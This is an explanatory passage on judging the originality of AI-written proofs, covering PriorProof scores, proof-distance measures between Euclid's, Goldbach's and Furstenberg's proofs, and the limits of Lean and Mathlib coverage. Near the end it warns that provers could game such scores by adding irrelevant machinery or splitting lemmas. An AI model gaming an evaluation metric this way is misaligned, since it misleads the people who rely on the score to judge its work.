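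Two proofs can also look very different and give the same results. In 1955 Hillel Furstenberg proved the infinitude of primes using topology, and by the dependency measures, his proof is further from Euclid's than Goldbach's is. But Nikolaou also treated each proof as a procedure that takes a finite list of primes and returns one that is missing. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Goldbach's proof returns 17, while Euclid's and Furstenberg's both return 211, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1. Those two agreed on all 1,024 lists tested. This depends on how one turns a certain lemma into a calculation, and with another reasonable choice they disagree. Nikolaou therefore recommends reporting several measures instead of a single distance.

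### Unusual is not the same as new

PriorProof compares a proof with earlier Lean proofs, but most mathematics is only in papers and books, so an AI system can copy an unusual route that PriorProof has no record of. For example, the sphere-packing proof used a Mellin transform that Miller had already seen in a 2016 paper. If similar theorems in Mathlib don't use that transform, PriorProof would score the step as surprising, whether or not the model had copied it.

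A routine proof can also settle a famous question. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, says that a map given by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. As Gao (2026) recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Levent Alpöge refuted it in three dimensions on 19 July 2026. He had found the counterexample with the help of a language model, and a computer can check it in seconds. The check needs little more than ordinary polynomial algebra, as one would expect in a proof about polynomials, so PriorProof would probably give it a low score. The hard part was finding the map, and the Lean proof contains no record of the search.

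*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses a simpler test with a similar flaw. It counts a statement as unoriginal if Lean's search command can prove it from a single Mathlib theorem. This reliably identifies some repeats, but only of theorems in Mathlib.

Nikolaou considers a large difference between two proofs better evidence of independence than a small difference is of copying, because similar proofs can arise independently. But a large difference is persuasive only if both formalizations followed the same conventions, since using different lemmas can make two versions of the same argument look different.

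Developers could also train a model to score well. Adding rare but irrelevant machinery to a proof raises its PriorProof score, and Somani warns against using the score as a reward. Nikolaou likewise expects provers to exploit any single measure, for example by splitting lemmas or taking detours.

Coverage limits all these methods, though it is improving. Nikolaou reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's October release have Lean versions. Gangloff reports that Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely without human help. If ordinary papers can be formalized this fast, an investigator who suspects a particular source could formalize both that paper and the AI proof against the same version of Mathlib and compare them step by step.
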